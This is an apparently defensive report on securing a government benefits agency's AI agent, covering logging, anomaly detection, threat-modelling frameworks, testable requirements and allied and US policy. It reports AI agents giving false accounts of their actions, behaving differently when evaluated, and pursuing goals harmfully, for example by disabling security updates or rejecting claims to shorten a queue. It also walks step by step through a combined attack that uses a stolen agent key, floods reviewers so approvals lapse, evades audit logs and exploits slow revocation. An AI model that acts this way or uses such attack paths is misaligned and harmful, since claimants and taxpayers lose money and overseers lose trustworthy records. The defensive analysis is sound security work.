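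The guidance also says a system should hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews and approves it. In the patching case, the agent could have installed the patch at once while the request to clean up the firewall logs waited. The reviewer would have needed to see who made the request, because an entry that names only the agent looks like routine maintenance.

Agencies have to delete old logs eventually, so they cannot review every deletion by hand. The benefits agency could approve a retention schedule once and let a program delete expired entries. A person would then review only requests to delete entries early, which should be rare enough to examine properly. Staff should also get an alert when a system stops sending logs, because switching off logging has the same effect as deleting the entries later.

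CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026, treats logging systems as critical to security because a compromise can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence". Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that the architecture separates data that must be immediately searchable, data that staff can retrieve later, and data that nobody may change. For the benefits agency, records of payment changes and approvals belong in unchangeable storage, while routine messages between programs can go in cheaper storage. CISA also warns against keeping an analytics platform's processed copy as the only long-term record, because processing can remove details that an investigator later needs.

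### Anomaly detection and its false alarms

Anomaly detection is meant to find harmful actions that every log records correctly. A program compares the agent's behaviour with fixed rules or its usual pattern, and raises an alarm or pauses the agent if it finds a deviation. For example, it could flag a day when the benefits agent changed three times as many bank accounts as usual. An early alarm also shortens the exposure window.

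Harmful actions are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose an agent takes 30,000 actions a day and three of them are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will produce about 300 false alarms a day and fewer than three real ones, so only about one alarm in 112 will be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the agency will need about 50 hours of staff time a day.

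Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 30 false alarms a day, and one alarm in 12 would be real. But a less sensitive detector usually misses more harmful actions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends anomaly detection without giving false alarm rates, so an agency would have to measure them on its own traffic before relying on a detector.

According to the guidance, detectors that learn normal behaviour may also fail to notice an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity until a clear anomaly appears. An attacker who raises one award a day by $40 may never cause such an anomaly.

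Exact checks therefore make a better starting point. A payment change with no matching entry in the agent's log, or five claimants whose payments suddenly go to the same bank account, gives staff something specific to investigate. Staff can then add statistical detection to look for patterns that no rule covers, and set its threshold to match the number of alarms they can check.

### An agent's stated reasons

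Many agents write an explanation of what they are doing, and the benefits agent adds one to the case log. Like the PocketOS agent's account of its deletion, this explanation may not give the real cause of a payment change, though it can look like the best evidence. An unaltered log proves that the agent wrote the explanation, but not that it is true. *Hearsay* found that most of what examiners cited from its ledger was the agent's own words.

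If the agent behaves correctly when it is run again, that does not explain the first run either. According to the guidance, agents can act differently even when their prompts appear identical.

In its architecture, CISA treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events, and tells agencies to preserve the link to the original record. The benefits agency could apply the same rule to its agent's case notes. A note recording that the award rose because monthly pay fell to $1,200 should link to the payslip and the tax agency's reply, so that a caseworker can check the pay figure and recalculate the award.

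That check can show that the decision was correct even though nobody knows exactly what caused the model to propose it. This matters to a claimant who appeals, because the agency has to defend the award under the benefit rules. An investigator looking for a prompt injection needs to know that cause, and should treat the stated reason only as a lead. A mismatch between the note and the action, such as a note that describes an address correction when the payment system shows a new bank account, is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

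### Full logging and privacy

A record of everything the benefits agent reads would contain payslips, medical letters and bank details. It would copy the most sensitive parts of the claims system into a log that security staff and contractors can often search. If an intruder reached that log, the resulting leak would be larger than the one the log was kept to investigate.

The agency can avoid much of this by logging actions in full but only referring to the content involved. An entry would give a document's number and hash, while the document stayed in the case file under its usual access rules. If the content is easy to guess, such as a monthly wage, the hash should include a secret value. Otherwise, somebody could hash every plausible wage and see which one matched.

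The model's own output needs different treatment, because no other system has a copy. The agency could encrypt it, limit access to named investigators and delete it sooner than the rest of the entry. *aiAuthZ* shows how to delete it without breaking a hash chain. It clears the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries themselves, and it logs each clearance. The hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, so the chain remains valid after the content is cleared.

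Once the agency clears the content, it can no longer see exactly what the model wrote. If a claimant has a year to appeal, clearing it after 90 days would destroy evidence that might help her. The agency should keep the content at least until the appeal deadline, and longer if she appeals.

### Log retention and public records

US agencies must follow separate rules on security logs and on public records, and both changed in 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14, 2026) rescinded OMB's 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, with immediate effect on 22 May 2026.

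OMB's previous logging memorandum set baselines of 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. Its replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. OMB found that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. M-26-14 does not cover national security systems.

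M-26-14 is inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs searchable. Its maturity model, which measures agencies' progress, requires only three months at Level 3 and six months at Level 4. Level 3 is the highest level with a deadline, which falls 320 days after the release of CISA's architecture, or around July 2027. An agency could therefore meet that deadline and still fall short of the memorandum's own six-month minimum. The model also requires regular hashing of logs from Level 3 and a two-stage approval for retiring them from Level 4. Agencies' logging plans were due on 18 November, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

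The shorter periods would have been long enough for the Medicare case, in which the agency learned of the intrusion after 84 days. The contents of the logs may be a greater problem. M-26-14 requires logs to record the identity used for an operation, the data affected and any change in privileges. A record of an agent working under a caseworker's login could meet the first requirement without showing that an agent was involved. The minimum list doesn't include delegation chains or the source of an instruction, so an agency that uses agents has to add them itself.

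The retention periods in M-26-14 also do not replace an agency's duties under records schedules, the approved rules on how long it keeps each kind of record. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained how those duties apply to AI in a memo dated 21 August 2026, according to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under the memo, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Whether material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it or using it in official business.

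NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* uses an audit trail of employees' AI use as an example. The trail isn't a federal record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one when the security department captures part of it for an investigation. The guidance mainly covers staff who use AI to research, summarise and draft, and none of its listed uses involves an agent that changes official records. Its test still suggests that the benefits agent's entry for claim 48213 is a record, because the agency relies on the entry to justify a payment. The agency would then have to keep the entry for as long as the schedule for that kind of record requires, which may be much longer than a year.

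Two parts of the guidance could leave gaps if an agency applied them carelessly. The guidance lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records once they have been used to create a later record. An agency might classify its agent's detailed log as intermediary and delete it as soon as the agent had written a case note, leaving only the agent's own account. NARA also says that information an outside AI platform passively retains is not necessarily "received" by the agency. If a contractor hosts the benefits agent, the contract should therefore require the contractor to deliver the logs to the agency's systems as it creates them.

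Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, starting on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering, and Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

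## Turning the threat model into security requirements

An agency cannot build every control at once, so it has to decide which harms matter most and what would count as preventing them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit group that publishes security advice, recommends making threat modelling part of software development. For the benefits agency, it could have eight steps:

1. List what the agency has to protect and the harms people could suffer.
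2. Draw the data flows and mark the trust boundaries.
3. List the threats at each boundary.
4. Rank them by impact and by how easily staff could reverse the harm.
5. Choose controls.
6. Write each control as a requirement that somebody can test.
7. Run the tests before the agent goes live and regularly afterwards.
8. Decide which events will reopen the model.

### Assets and harms

It helps to consider the people an agent could harm before considering attackers. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) list everyone an agent affects, ask what each person values, and treat harm to any of those values as a possible loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent reschedules the meeting but reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody attacked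 the agent and every tool worked properly.

The benefits agent could make a similar mistake by mentioning the claimant's illness when writing to an employer about a payslip. A team that asked only what an attacker might want would probably miss this risk.

| Who | What they value | Possible loss | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | The right payment on time | Too little money, or none | Partly: the agency can pay arrears, but a claimant may already have lost her home |
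| Claimants | Privacy | Tax or medical details reach somebody with no right to them | No |
| Taxpayers | Payments only to people entitled to them | Money goes to a criminal's account | Rarely, once the money has left |
| Caseworkers | An accurate record of their work | Blame for a change the agent made | Only if the records identify the agent |
| The tax agency | Control over who reads its records | Answers to queries that no caseworker asked for | No |

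### Data flows and trust boundaries

The usual STRIDE diagram has separate symbols for processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors. An agent can be all four, as the security consultancy Bishop Fox points out in *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The team should therefore draw the agent's model, the software around the model, the agent's memory and each tool as separate parts.

This adds two boundaries to the benefits agent's existing four. One is between the agent and the caseworker who reads its summaries. The other is between one claim and the next, because notes in the agent's memory can carry false information between claims.

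| Boundary | What crosses it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public and agent | Letters and payslips | Hidden text changes the agent's actions, or padding uses up its budget |
| Agent and tax agency | Earnings queries | An impostor uses the agent's token, or a revoked agent still gets answers |
| Agent and payment system | Changes to awards and bank accounts | The agent makes a change that the requester had no right to make |
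| Agency and contractor | Everything the agent sends to the model | The contractor changes the model without notice or loses records |
| Agent and caseworker | Summaries and requests for approval | A misleading summary wins approval |
| One claim and the next | Notes in memory | False information from one claim affects another |

For each flow, the team should write down which credential the agent uses and everything else that credential allows. At PocketOS, this would have shown that a token for managing web domains could also delete live data, provided somebody knew the token existed.

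### Ranking the threats

The team can rank threats first by how bad the harm would be and whether staff could undo it. Likelihood is a weaker guide because the available figures vary so much. Measured success rates for prompt injection, for example, range from 0.2% to more than 80%, depending on the model and the test.

For the benefits agency, the theft of thousands of tax records and the diversion of large back payments should rank highest, because staff can seldom reverse either. Missing audit records come next, since they can hide both. A wrong monthly award ranks lower if staff can correct it before the claimant falls behind on rent.

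A threat's rank can also depend on the rest of the system. Narajala and Narayan rate the impact of resource abuse on businesses as medium. That rating is about right for the benefits agency if existing awards continue while the agent is down. If payments stop whenever the agent does, the same attack could leave thousands of people without money, so it should rank near the top.

### One attack that uses all five threats

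A ranked list treats each threat separately, but an attacker can combine them. Suppose the agency ended its pilot of a reminders agent but never cancelled the agent's key. That agent could read claims and pass tasks to the benefits agent, but it could not change payments.

Suppose also that a person has to approve each new bank account, but the payment system approves any request that nobody answers within four hours. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists such timeouts as a threat, because requests that an attacker submits on a Friday can go through before anyone returns on Monday.

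1. **Identity spoofing:** On Friday at 14.00, a thief who has found the key in a contractor's files signs in as the reminders agent.
2. **Privilege escalation:** The thief asks the benefits agent to change the bank accounts on 50 claims, each with a back payment of $1,800 due on Monday night. The benefits agent requests the changes with its own rights.
3. **Resource abuse:** The thief also sends 600 trivial requests that need approval. The reviewers go home before they reach the bank accounts, and the payment system approves those changes automatically.
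4. **Audit evasion:** The payment log names only the benefits agent, whose case notes describe the changes as routine corrections. Nobody notices, and $90,000 leaves on Monday night.
5. **Delayed revocation:** Claimants complain on Tuesday morning, and staff disable the benefits agent. They don't know about the old key, so the thief goes on reading claims until they find it on Friday.

One control at each step would break this path, but the later ones would leave the thief with more.

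| Step | Control that breaks the path | What the thief still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity spoofing | The reminders agent's registration expires when the pilot ends | Nothing |
| Privilege escalation | The payment system checks the requester's rights as well as the benefits agent's | Some claim records |
| Resource abuse | The payment system refuses requests that nobody has approved | Claim records, and money only if a hurried reviewer approves a change |
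| Audit evasion | A program checks every hour that a person approved each new bank account, and holds the payment if not | Claim records, but no money |
| Delayed revocation | One order revokes every agent in the delegation chain, including the one that started the task | $90,000 and nearly four days of claim records |

The expiry date is probably the cheapest of these controls, but it would not stop someone who stole the key of an agent still in use. The agency therefore needs several controls that do not all depend on the same system. The first two rely on the identity service and its registry, so an intruder who controlled that service could defeat both. The hourly check would still work if it used the payment system's own record of approvals.

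### Writing requirements that somebody can test

"Access must be revocable" is a poor requirement, because an agency that takes three days to cut off an agent can claim to meet it. A better version is "Every connected system must refuse the agent's requests within five minutes of an order to revoke access." This specifies what has to act, what it has to do, how long it has and when that time starts. To test it, the agency also needs a list of connected systems.

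The five minutes are illustrative. The agency should base its own figure on how much harm the agent could do in that time. At two calls a second, a hijacked agent could make 600 calls in five minutes. If each call returns one person's earnings and 600 exposed records would be too many, the agency needs a shorter limit or a cap on how many records the agent can read. The requirement doesn't cover the time before someone gives the order, so detection needs its own target.

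Software needs even more exact wording. Doshi and colleagues start with a requirement that their calendar agent "promptly notify" people when a meeting changes. They turn it into a rule that one email to every attendee must directly follow each update. They then sort such rules into four kinds, which the benefits agency could use as follows:

- **Block:** The agent can never send text from a medical letter to an employer.
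- **Require:** A letter to the claimant's previous address must follow every change of address.
- **Allow:** The agent can query the earnings of the claimant whose case is open without asking anyone.
- **Confirm:** A person must approve every new bank account.

A separate program checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs, so the agent cannot ignore the rules. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model of a system for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none up to a set length once they were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

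This is evidence only that the logic works, because the program to enforce the rules did not yet exist. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a tool labels a medical letter as public, the first rule above will let it through.

### Requirements for the benefits agent

The numbers in this table are also illustrative.

| Threat | Requirement | Acceptance test | Evidence to keep | Remaining risk |
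|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity spoofing | The tax agency and the payment system refuse any request unless the agent is in the registry and proves that it holds its own key | Copy a valid token to another computer and send 20 requests to each system. All 40 must fail. | Both systems' refusal logs, with times and token IDs | An intruder who controls the agent's own computer can still use the key there |
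| Privilege escalation | The payment system makes a change only if the requester, the agent and the task all allow it | Use the agent's credential to send one request that breaks each rule. All must fail. | The requests, the refusals and the version of the rules | The agent can still enter a wrong amount on the right claim |
| Resource abuse | No claim exceeds its budget across all agents, and one claimant's documents do not delay other claims by more than ten minutes | Submit padded documents and false tool errors alongside 100 normal claims. Measure the cost and the delay. | Spending per claim, waiting times and the claims that went to caseworkers | Honest claimants with long histories wait for a caseworker |
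| Delayed revocation | Every connected system refuses the agent, and any agent working for it, within five minutes of the order | Revoke the agent while it holds fresh tokens and has delegated a task. Send each system a harmless request every ten seconds until all refuse. | The time of the order and of the last request each system accepted | The agent can do harm before the order, and payments it has already scheduled may still go out |
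| Audit evasion | Every payment change has a log entry that the agent cannot alter, naming the person, the agent and the task. A mismatch raises an alarm within an hour. | In a test copy, delete one entry, alter another and make one change without an entry. The alarm must report all three. | The comparison reports and the latest hash, which the auditor holds | Both logs may agree about a payment that is wrong |

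To test for privilege escalation, the tester sends the forbidden requests directly to the payment system, as if an attacker already fully controlled the agent, instead of trying to deceive the model. If the system refuses them all, the result still holds when the agency changes the model, provided that the rules and credentials stay the same.

Tests that depend on the model's behaviour give weaker assurance. If the agency sends 300 malicious letters and the agent resists them all, such attacks could still succeed about 1% of the time, because an attack with that success rate has a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real attackers may also write better letters than the testers did. The Australian Signals Directorate also says in its guidance that small changes in wording can change evaluation results, and that some agents behave differently when being evaluated.

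Each requirement should also refer to one of the losses the team listed at the start. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes this kind of tracing for safety analysis, in which a specific hazard and loss justify each requirement. The team can then find requirements that address no listed loss, which may be a waste of money, and losses that no requirement addresses. For example, no requirement in the table above stops the agent from mentioning a claimant's illness to an employer, so the agency has to add the blocking rule as a sixth requirement.

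### When to reopen the model

The security requirements are based on the system as it was when the team modeled it. The agency should specify which changes to the system require the team to review the threat model, and block those changes until the review is complete.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | What the agent could do by combining it with the tools and rights it already has |
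| A new model, or a new version | Resistance to prompt injection, cost per claim and the quality of its summaries |
| A new data source | Who can write to it, and what private data it adds |
| A new contractor or connected agency | Who can revoke access, and who holds the logs |
| An incident or a failed test | Whether the same weakness exists elsewhere |

Some changes are not announced. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool's behaviour changes after deployment. The agency can detect some of these changes by storing a hash of each tool's definition and refusing to use the tool if the hash no longer matches. The hash stays the same if a contractor changes the software but not the definition, so staff also need to run known test documents through the tool periodically.

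### Where to look for threats

The team doesn't have to think of every threat itself. The allied guidance recommends threat catalogues from OWASP and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, as well as a method called STPA-Sec. These would reveal different problems in the benefits agent.

| Source | What it is | What it would find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic lists | 17 threats with countermeasures, and a shorter top ten | Identity spoofing, excess privilege, overload, untraceable actions and overwhelmed reviewers | Slow revocation as a threat of its own |
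| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems | Ways to plant false material in what the agent reads | A misread payslip, because there is no attacker |
| MAESTRO | A method for examining an agent layer by layer | A contractor's change to the model that also affects the agency's checks and logs | Whether a caseworker has the legal power to make a change |
| ATFAA | Nine threats, with a set of countermeasures called SHIELD | Gradual changes in the agent's goals, and a caseworker who trusts it too much | Slow revocation as a threat of its own |
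| STPA-Sec | A method that starts from losses and examines who controls what | Slow or mistaken revocation, and harm when every part works as designed | Specific attack techniques |

#### OWASP's lists

OWASP's longer list has close matches for four of the five threats. For the fifth, delayed revocation, the nearest entry is identity spoofing, which mentions that a thief with an agent's permanent identity can have long-term access. A team that used only this list might therefore protect the agent's key well but never measure how long revoking it takes.

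The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is easier to use but less precise. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that its entries "are not theoretical risks", but they give a named example for only six of the ten. *MCP-38* found that a tool that changes its behaviour fits several categories but none exactly. This is a problem if an agency assigns each category to a different team, because each team may assume that another is handling it.

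#### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS has grown quickly. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents. MITRE (2026) reported in May that a wider project had added more than 45, and over 20 case studies. The August 2026 release contained 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 countermeasures, according to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*.

Some older criticisms of ATLAS may therefore be out of date. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found gaps in ATLAS's coverage of systems that coordinate agents. The report's other main criticism, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, matters more for the benefits agency. A catalogue of past attacks is a good source of realistic tests, but it can't contain an attack that nobody has reported. It also wouldn't list an agent's honest mistakes, because they aren't attacks.

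#### MAESTRO and ATFAA

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. According to IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, the framework's original seven layers include the model, its data, the agent software, the computers it runs on and the monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance has since expanded the framework to ten layers. A guide also called *MAESTRO* presents the method as a complement to OWASP's list because it helps a team find threats that cross layers.

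A team with one agent and a few tools may not need all ten layers. The method is more useful when several contractors each supply a layer and nobody is responsible for the connections between them.

ATFAA is Narajala and Narayan's list of threats, and their ratings for four of them appear alongside STRIDE above. It also lists "oversight saturation", which describes the 600 trivial requests in the attack on the benefits agency. SHIELD, its set of countermeasures, includes temporary access that ends automatically, but ATFAA does not list the threat of access that fails to end when it should.

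#### STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that engineers use in fields such as aviation. STPA-Sec extends it to security. A team lists the losses it wants to prevent, diagrams who controls what, and then works out how each command could cause a loss. A command can cause a loss if it is missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long.

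Applying these prompts to the command "revoke the agent" identifies problems that the catalogues lack. Failing to issue the command leaves an orphaned agent, issuing it by mistake stops an essential service, and issuing it late lengthens the exposure window. Applying the prompts to "change the award" also identifies a wrong payment that involves no attacker.

The method is slow, and it won't reveal that an attacker might hide text in a file name. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls it "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious", and notes that many researchers now use language models to draft the analysis. Such a tool can miss a hazard, so the paper applies STPA to the tool as well. An agency that uses one should at least have an engineer check the list of commands, because any command missing from it won't be analysed.

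#### Choosing among them

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3%. That figure is probably a share of the maximum score, not the share of threats covered, because they also found that no framework covered a majority of any category. They used generative AI to draft the threats and a certified specialist to review them, so small differences between the scores mean little. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, where an agent may act differently given the same input.

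The benefits agency could reasonably start with the losses and commands from STPA-Sec, use OWASP's longer list to check for omissions, and take test cases from ATLAS. If the agency has time for only one source, OWASP's list is the easiest, but the agency should add revocation to it.

### Can anyone list what an unpredictable agent will do?

A threat model that had to predict an agent's behaviour would fail, because no team can list everything the agent might do. An agent that has six tools and makes 15 calls can use them in about 470 billion sequences (6¹⁵), before counting the values it might pass to them. The allied guidance acknowledges that this unpredictability makes it difficult to assess an agent's risks fully before deployment.

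But the agency can list what the agent can reach. The benefits agent needs only four connections, and each accepts a limited set of requests. If the network blocks the agent from the pensions system, none of the 470 billion sequences can change a pension, so the team doesn't need to know which ones the model might produce. The team needs a requirement for each thing the agent can reach, and a system outside the model to enforce it.

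The check has to run before the agent acts. Sharma and Shah point out that a filter on the agent's final output may run after the harm has occurred. For example, a filter that checks the message "I have updated the bank account" runs after the account has changed.

This approach requires a complete list and narrow tools. A token in a forgotten file extends the agent's reach without anyone knowing, as happened at PocketOS. A tool that runs any system command can do whatever the computer allows, which makes the list nearly useless. Doshi and colleagues therefore prefer agents built for one task, since nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

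#### Harm within the agent's authority

Limiting what an agent can reach does not prevent it from misusing the access it legitimately has. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a tool that accepts the instruction "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker persuades the agent that valid records are old. The agent deletes them, then uses an email tool it is allowed to use to send the summary and the affected data outside the organisation. Each action is within policy, but the result is a serious breach.

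An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a claimant earns $1,200 every four weeks, which averages $1,300 a month because a year contains 13 four-week periods, but the agent records $1,200 a month. If the award falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she receives $50 a month too much and may later have to repay it.

The request comes from the right agent, concerns the right claim and stays below a $100 approval threshold. Both logs record the same amount. The tax agency's figure won't reveal the error if the tax agency also lists pay by pay period. If 3% of the 2,000 claims the paying agency handles each day contain this error, then after 20 working days it will be overpaying 1,200 people by a total of $60,000 a month.

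An agent may also meet its target in a way that defeats the purpose. The guidance describes an agent that disables security updates because its task is to keep a system running without interruption. A benefits agent told to shorten the queue might reject claims as incomplete. The agency can remove that agent's right to reject claims, but an agent whose job is to set awards needs the right to set them.

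To find such errors, the agency has to check results as well as permissions. A caseworker could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's answers. If 3% of awards are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong award (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Ordinary software can also recalculate any award that follows a fixed formula. Neither check works well where the rules require judgement, such as deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to leave a job, because two careful caseworkers may disagree.

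### When the agency should not use an agent

If ordinary software can recalculate every award, the agency may not need an agent to calculate them. The allied guidance tells organisations to consider other solutions, including removing low-value processes, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the benefits agent, which reads tax records and changes people's income. Doshi and colleagues also accept that some high-stakes settings may call for "exclusion altogether".

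The agency has several choices between full automation and none.

| Option | How it would work | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the task | The tax agency sends earnings every month, so most claimants no longer submit payslips | Errors in the tax data, and a new link between the agencies to protect |
| Use an ordinary program | Software calculates awards from fixed fields | Software faults and stolen credentials, but no prompt injection |
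| Use a model without tools | The model copies figures from a payslip into a form, and a caseworker does the rest | Wrong or manipulated figures |
| Let an agent prepare changes | The agent collects the evidence and drafts a change, and a caseworker makes it | Exposed records and misleading summaries |
| Let an agent make changes | The agent updates the award itself | All five threats, and harm within its authority |

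The agency should compare the agent with the best alternative, not with doing everything by hand. If an ordinary program can handle the 1,600 simplest of the day's 2,000 claims, the other 400 take caseworkers 100 hours at 15 minutes each. An agent can then save at most 100 more hours a day, all on the most complicated claims, where its mistakes are hardest to detect.

Doing without an agent also causes harm. Caseworkers misread payslips, and a claimant who waits six weeks for a decision may suffer more than one who receives a slightly wrong award after a day. The agency can limit both kinds of harm by starting with an agent that only drafts changes, and comparing its drafts with caseworkers' decisions for a few months. If the drafts are at least as accurate, it could then let the agent make small, reversible changes, and withdraw that permission if later samples show more errors.

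Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance tells organisations to define who owns the risk. For the benefits agent, this should be a senior official who is accountable for the payments, not the team that built the agent or the company that sold it. The official should sign the last column of the requirements table before the agent goes live. An official who is unwilling to sign should choose one of the options that give the agent less power.

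## What governments require today and how far agencies comply

Most of what governments have published about agents is voluntary, including the allied advice to use them only for low-risk tasks. The official who accepts the benefits agent's remaining risks could ignore that advice without breaking the law. The binding rules mostly cover government software in general, and agencies have to work out for themselves how those rules apply to agents.

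### The allied guidance

Six agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They were the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand, and CISA and the NSA from the United States. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry. A disclaimer describes the content as general and denies liability for any loss from relying on it.

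In its announcement, CISA only urges readers to implement this guidance. CISA can issue binding directives to US civilian agencies, but the guidance isn't one. The guidance's text doesn't support Kovalsky's claim that knowing what an agent can reach "is now a named federal security requirement".

The six agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent has more rights than it needs, or somebody steals its identity.
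- Design and configuration: the organisation sets the system up badly, for example by checking the agent's rights only when it starts.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, gives false information about its actions, or obeys an attacker's text.
- Structure: a fault or an attack spreads through connected agents and tools, or uses up their resources.
- Accountability: nobody can establish which agent or decision caused an outcome, or staff rely on an answer that the model made up.

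Identity spoofing and privilege escalation both fall under privilege, resource abuse under structure, and audit evasion mostly under accountability. Delayed revocation has no category of its own. The closest passage covers systems that keep acting on an old decision to allow access, which the six agencies treat as a design fault. An agency that copied the five headings into its risk register could easily leave revocation out.

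The recommendations cover an agent's design, development, deployment and operation. An agency that buys an agent will mostly need the advice on deployment and operation, but it can turn the design advice into questions for the vendor, such as whether each agent has its own key.

The six agencies recommend modelling threats during planning, before the agent goes live. They also recommend testing the plan for responding to a compromised agent and having outsiders regularly review systems with high privileges. But they don't specify what a threat model must contain or who must approve it, so an agency that draws a single diagram could claim to have followed the advice. The six agencies also warn that existing threat catalogues focus on language models and may miss attacks that only work on agents.

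The guidance is inconsistent about whether agencies should use agents for more than low-risk tasks. Its introduction advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but its conclusion advises them to deploy agents in stages, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which suggests that riskier tasks could follow. It doesn't define low risk in either place.

### Federal rules in the United States

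NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative contains no requirements, so agencies have nothing to comply with. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry's own standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' identity and security. Wide adoption of agents is one of the initiative's stated aims.

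NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update, an organisation should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, involve a person when the stakes rise, and record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot change. NIST also warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient". To stop a confused deputy, for example, an organisation needs controlled delegation, narrow permissions and access decisions made by fixed rules outside the model. NIST plans to follow the principles with a practice guide based on laboratory builds, but in November the NCCoE was still collecting comments on the project's scope.

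NIST's control overlays could matter more to agencies because they build on rules that already apply. Federal agencies have to choose security measures for each system from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system and can fill in values the catalogue leaves open. For example, an overlay for AI agents could set a time limit for revoking tokens.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that scores claims for fraud risk. As of 2 December 2026, the project page listed no draft for agents. Its only update since January was in October, when the project was renamed to match the government's new term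 for AI.

OMB's policies are binding but mostly apply to AI agents indirectly. Its logging memorandum, M-26-14, sets retention periods but does not require logs to show that an agent was involved. Kovalsky points out that an older memorandum, M-22-09, and Executive Order 14028 already require, in principle, continuous verification before access. In April 2025, OMB's M-25-21 gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, human oversight and a route of appeal. An agent that decides awards would count as high-impact, but the practices set no standard for its tokens or for how quickly staff must be able to cut it off.

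#### What FedRAMP checks when an agency buys a service

FedRAMP is the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Its Consolidated Rules took effect on 4 July (FedRAMP, 2026). Among other things, they require each agency to maintain a policy that follows M-24-15, OMB's memorandum on the programme.

AI services can get through the checks sooner. GSA (2025), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, announced in August 2025 that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service has to meet FedRAMP's criteria, which include:

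- single sign-on, access based on each user's role, and automatic creation and removal of accounts
- separation of each customer's data, with no information from training on that data leaving without permission
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- the ability to meet the authorisation requirements within two months.

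These criteria protect employees' accounts, but none covers an agent that acts for an employee. A service would still meet them all if an agency gave it far too many rights in a payment system. The agency's own contract therefore has to include the missing terms, such as delivery of the agent's logs, notice before the supplier changes the model, and the agency's right to issue and revoke the agent's credentials.

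### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain helped write the allied guidance, which recommends Britain's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI as further reading. Neither document obliges a British department to change how it runs an agent.

Australia has moved towards binding rules since the Medicare incident, but the reporting duty the prime minister promised still has no start date. The duty would apply to AI developers, not to agencies that run agents.

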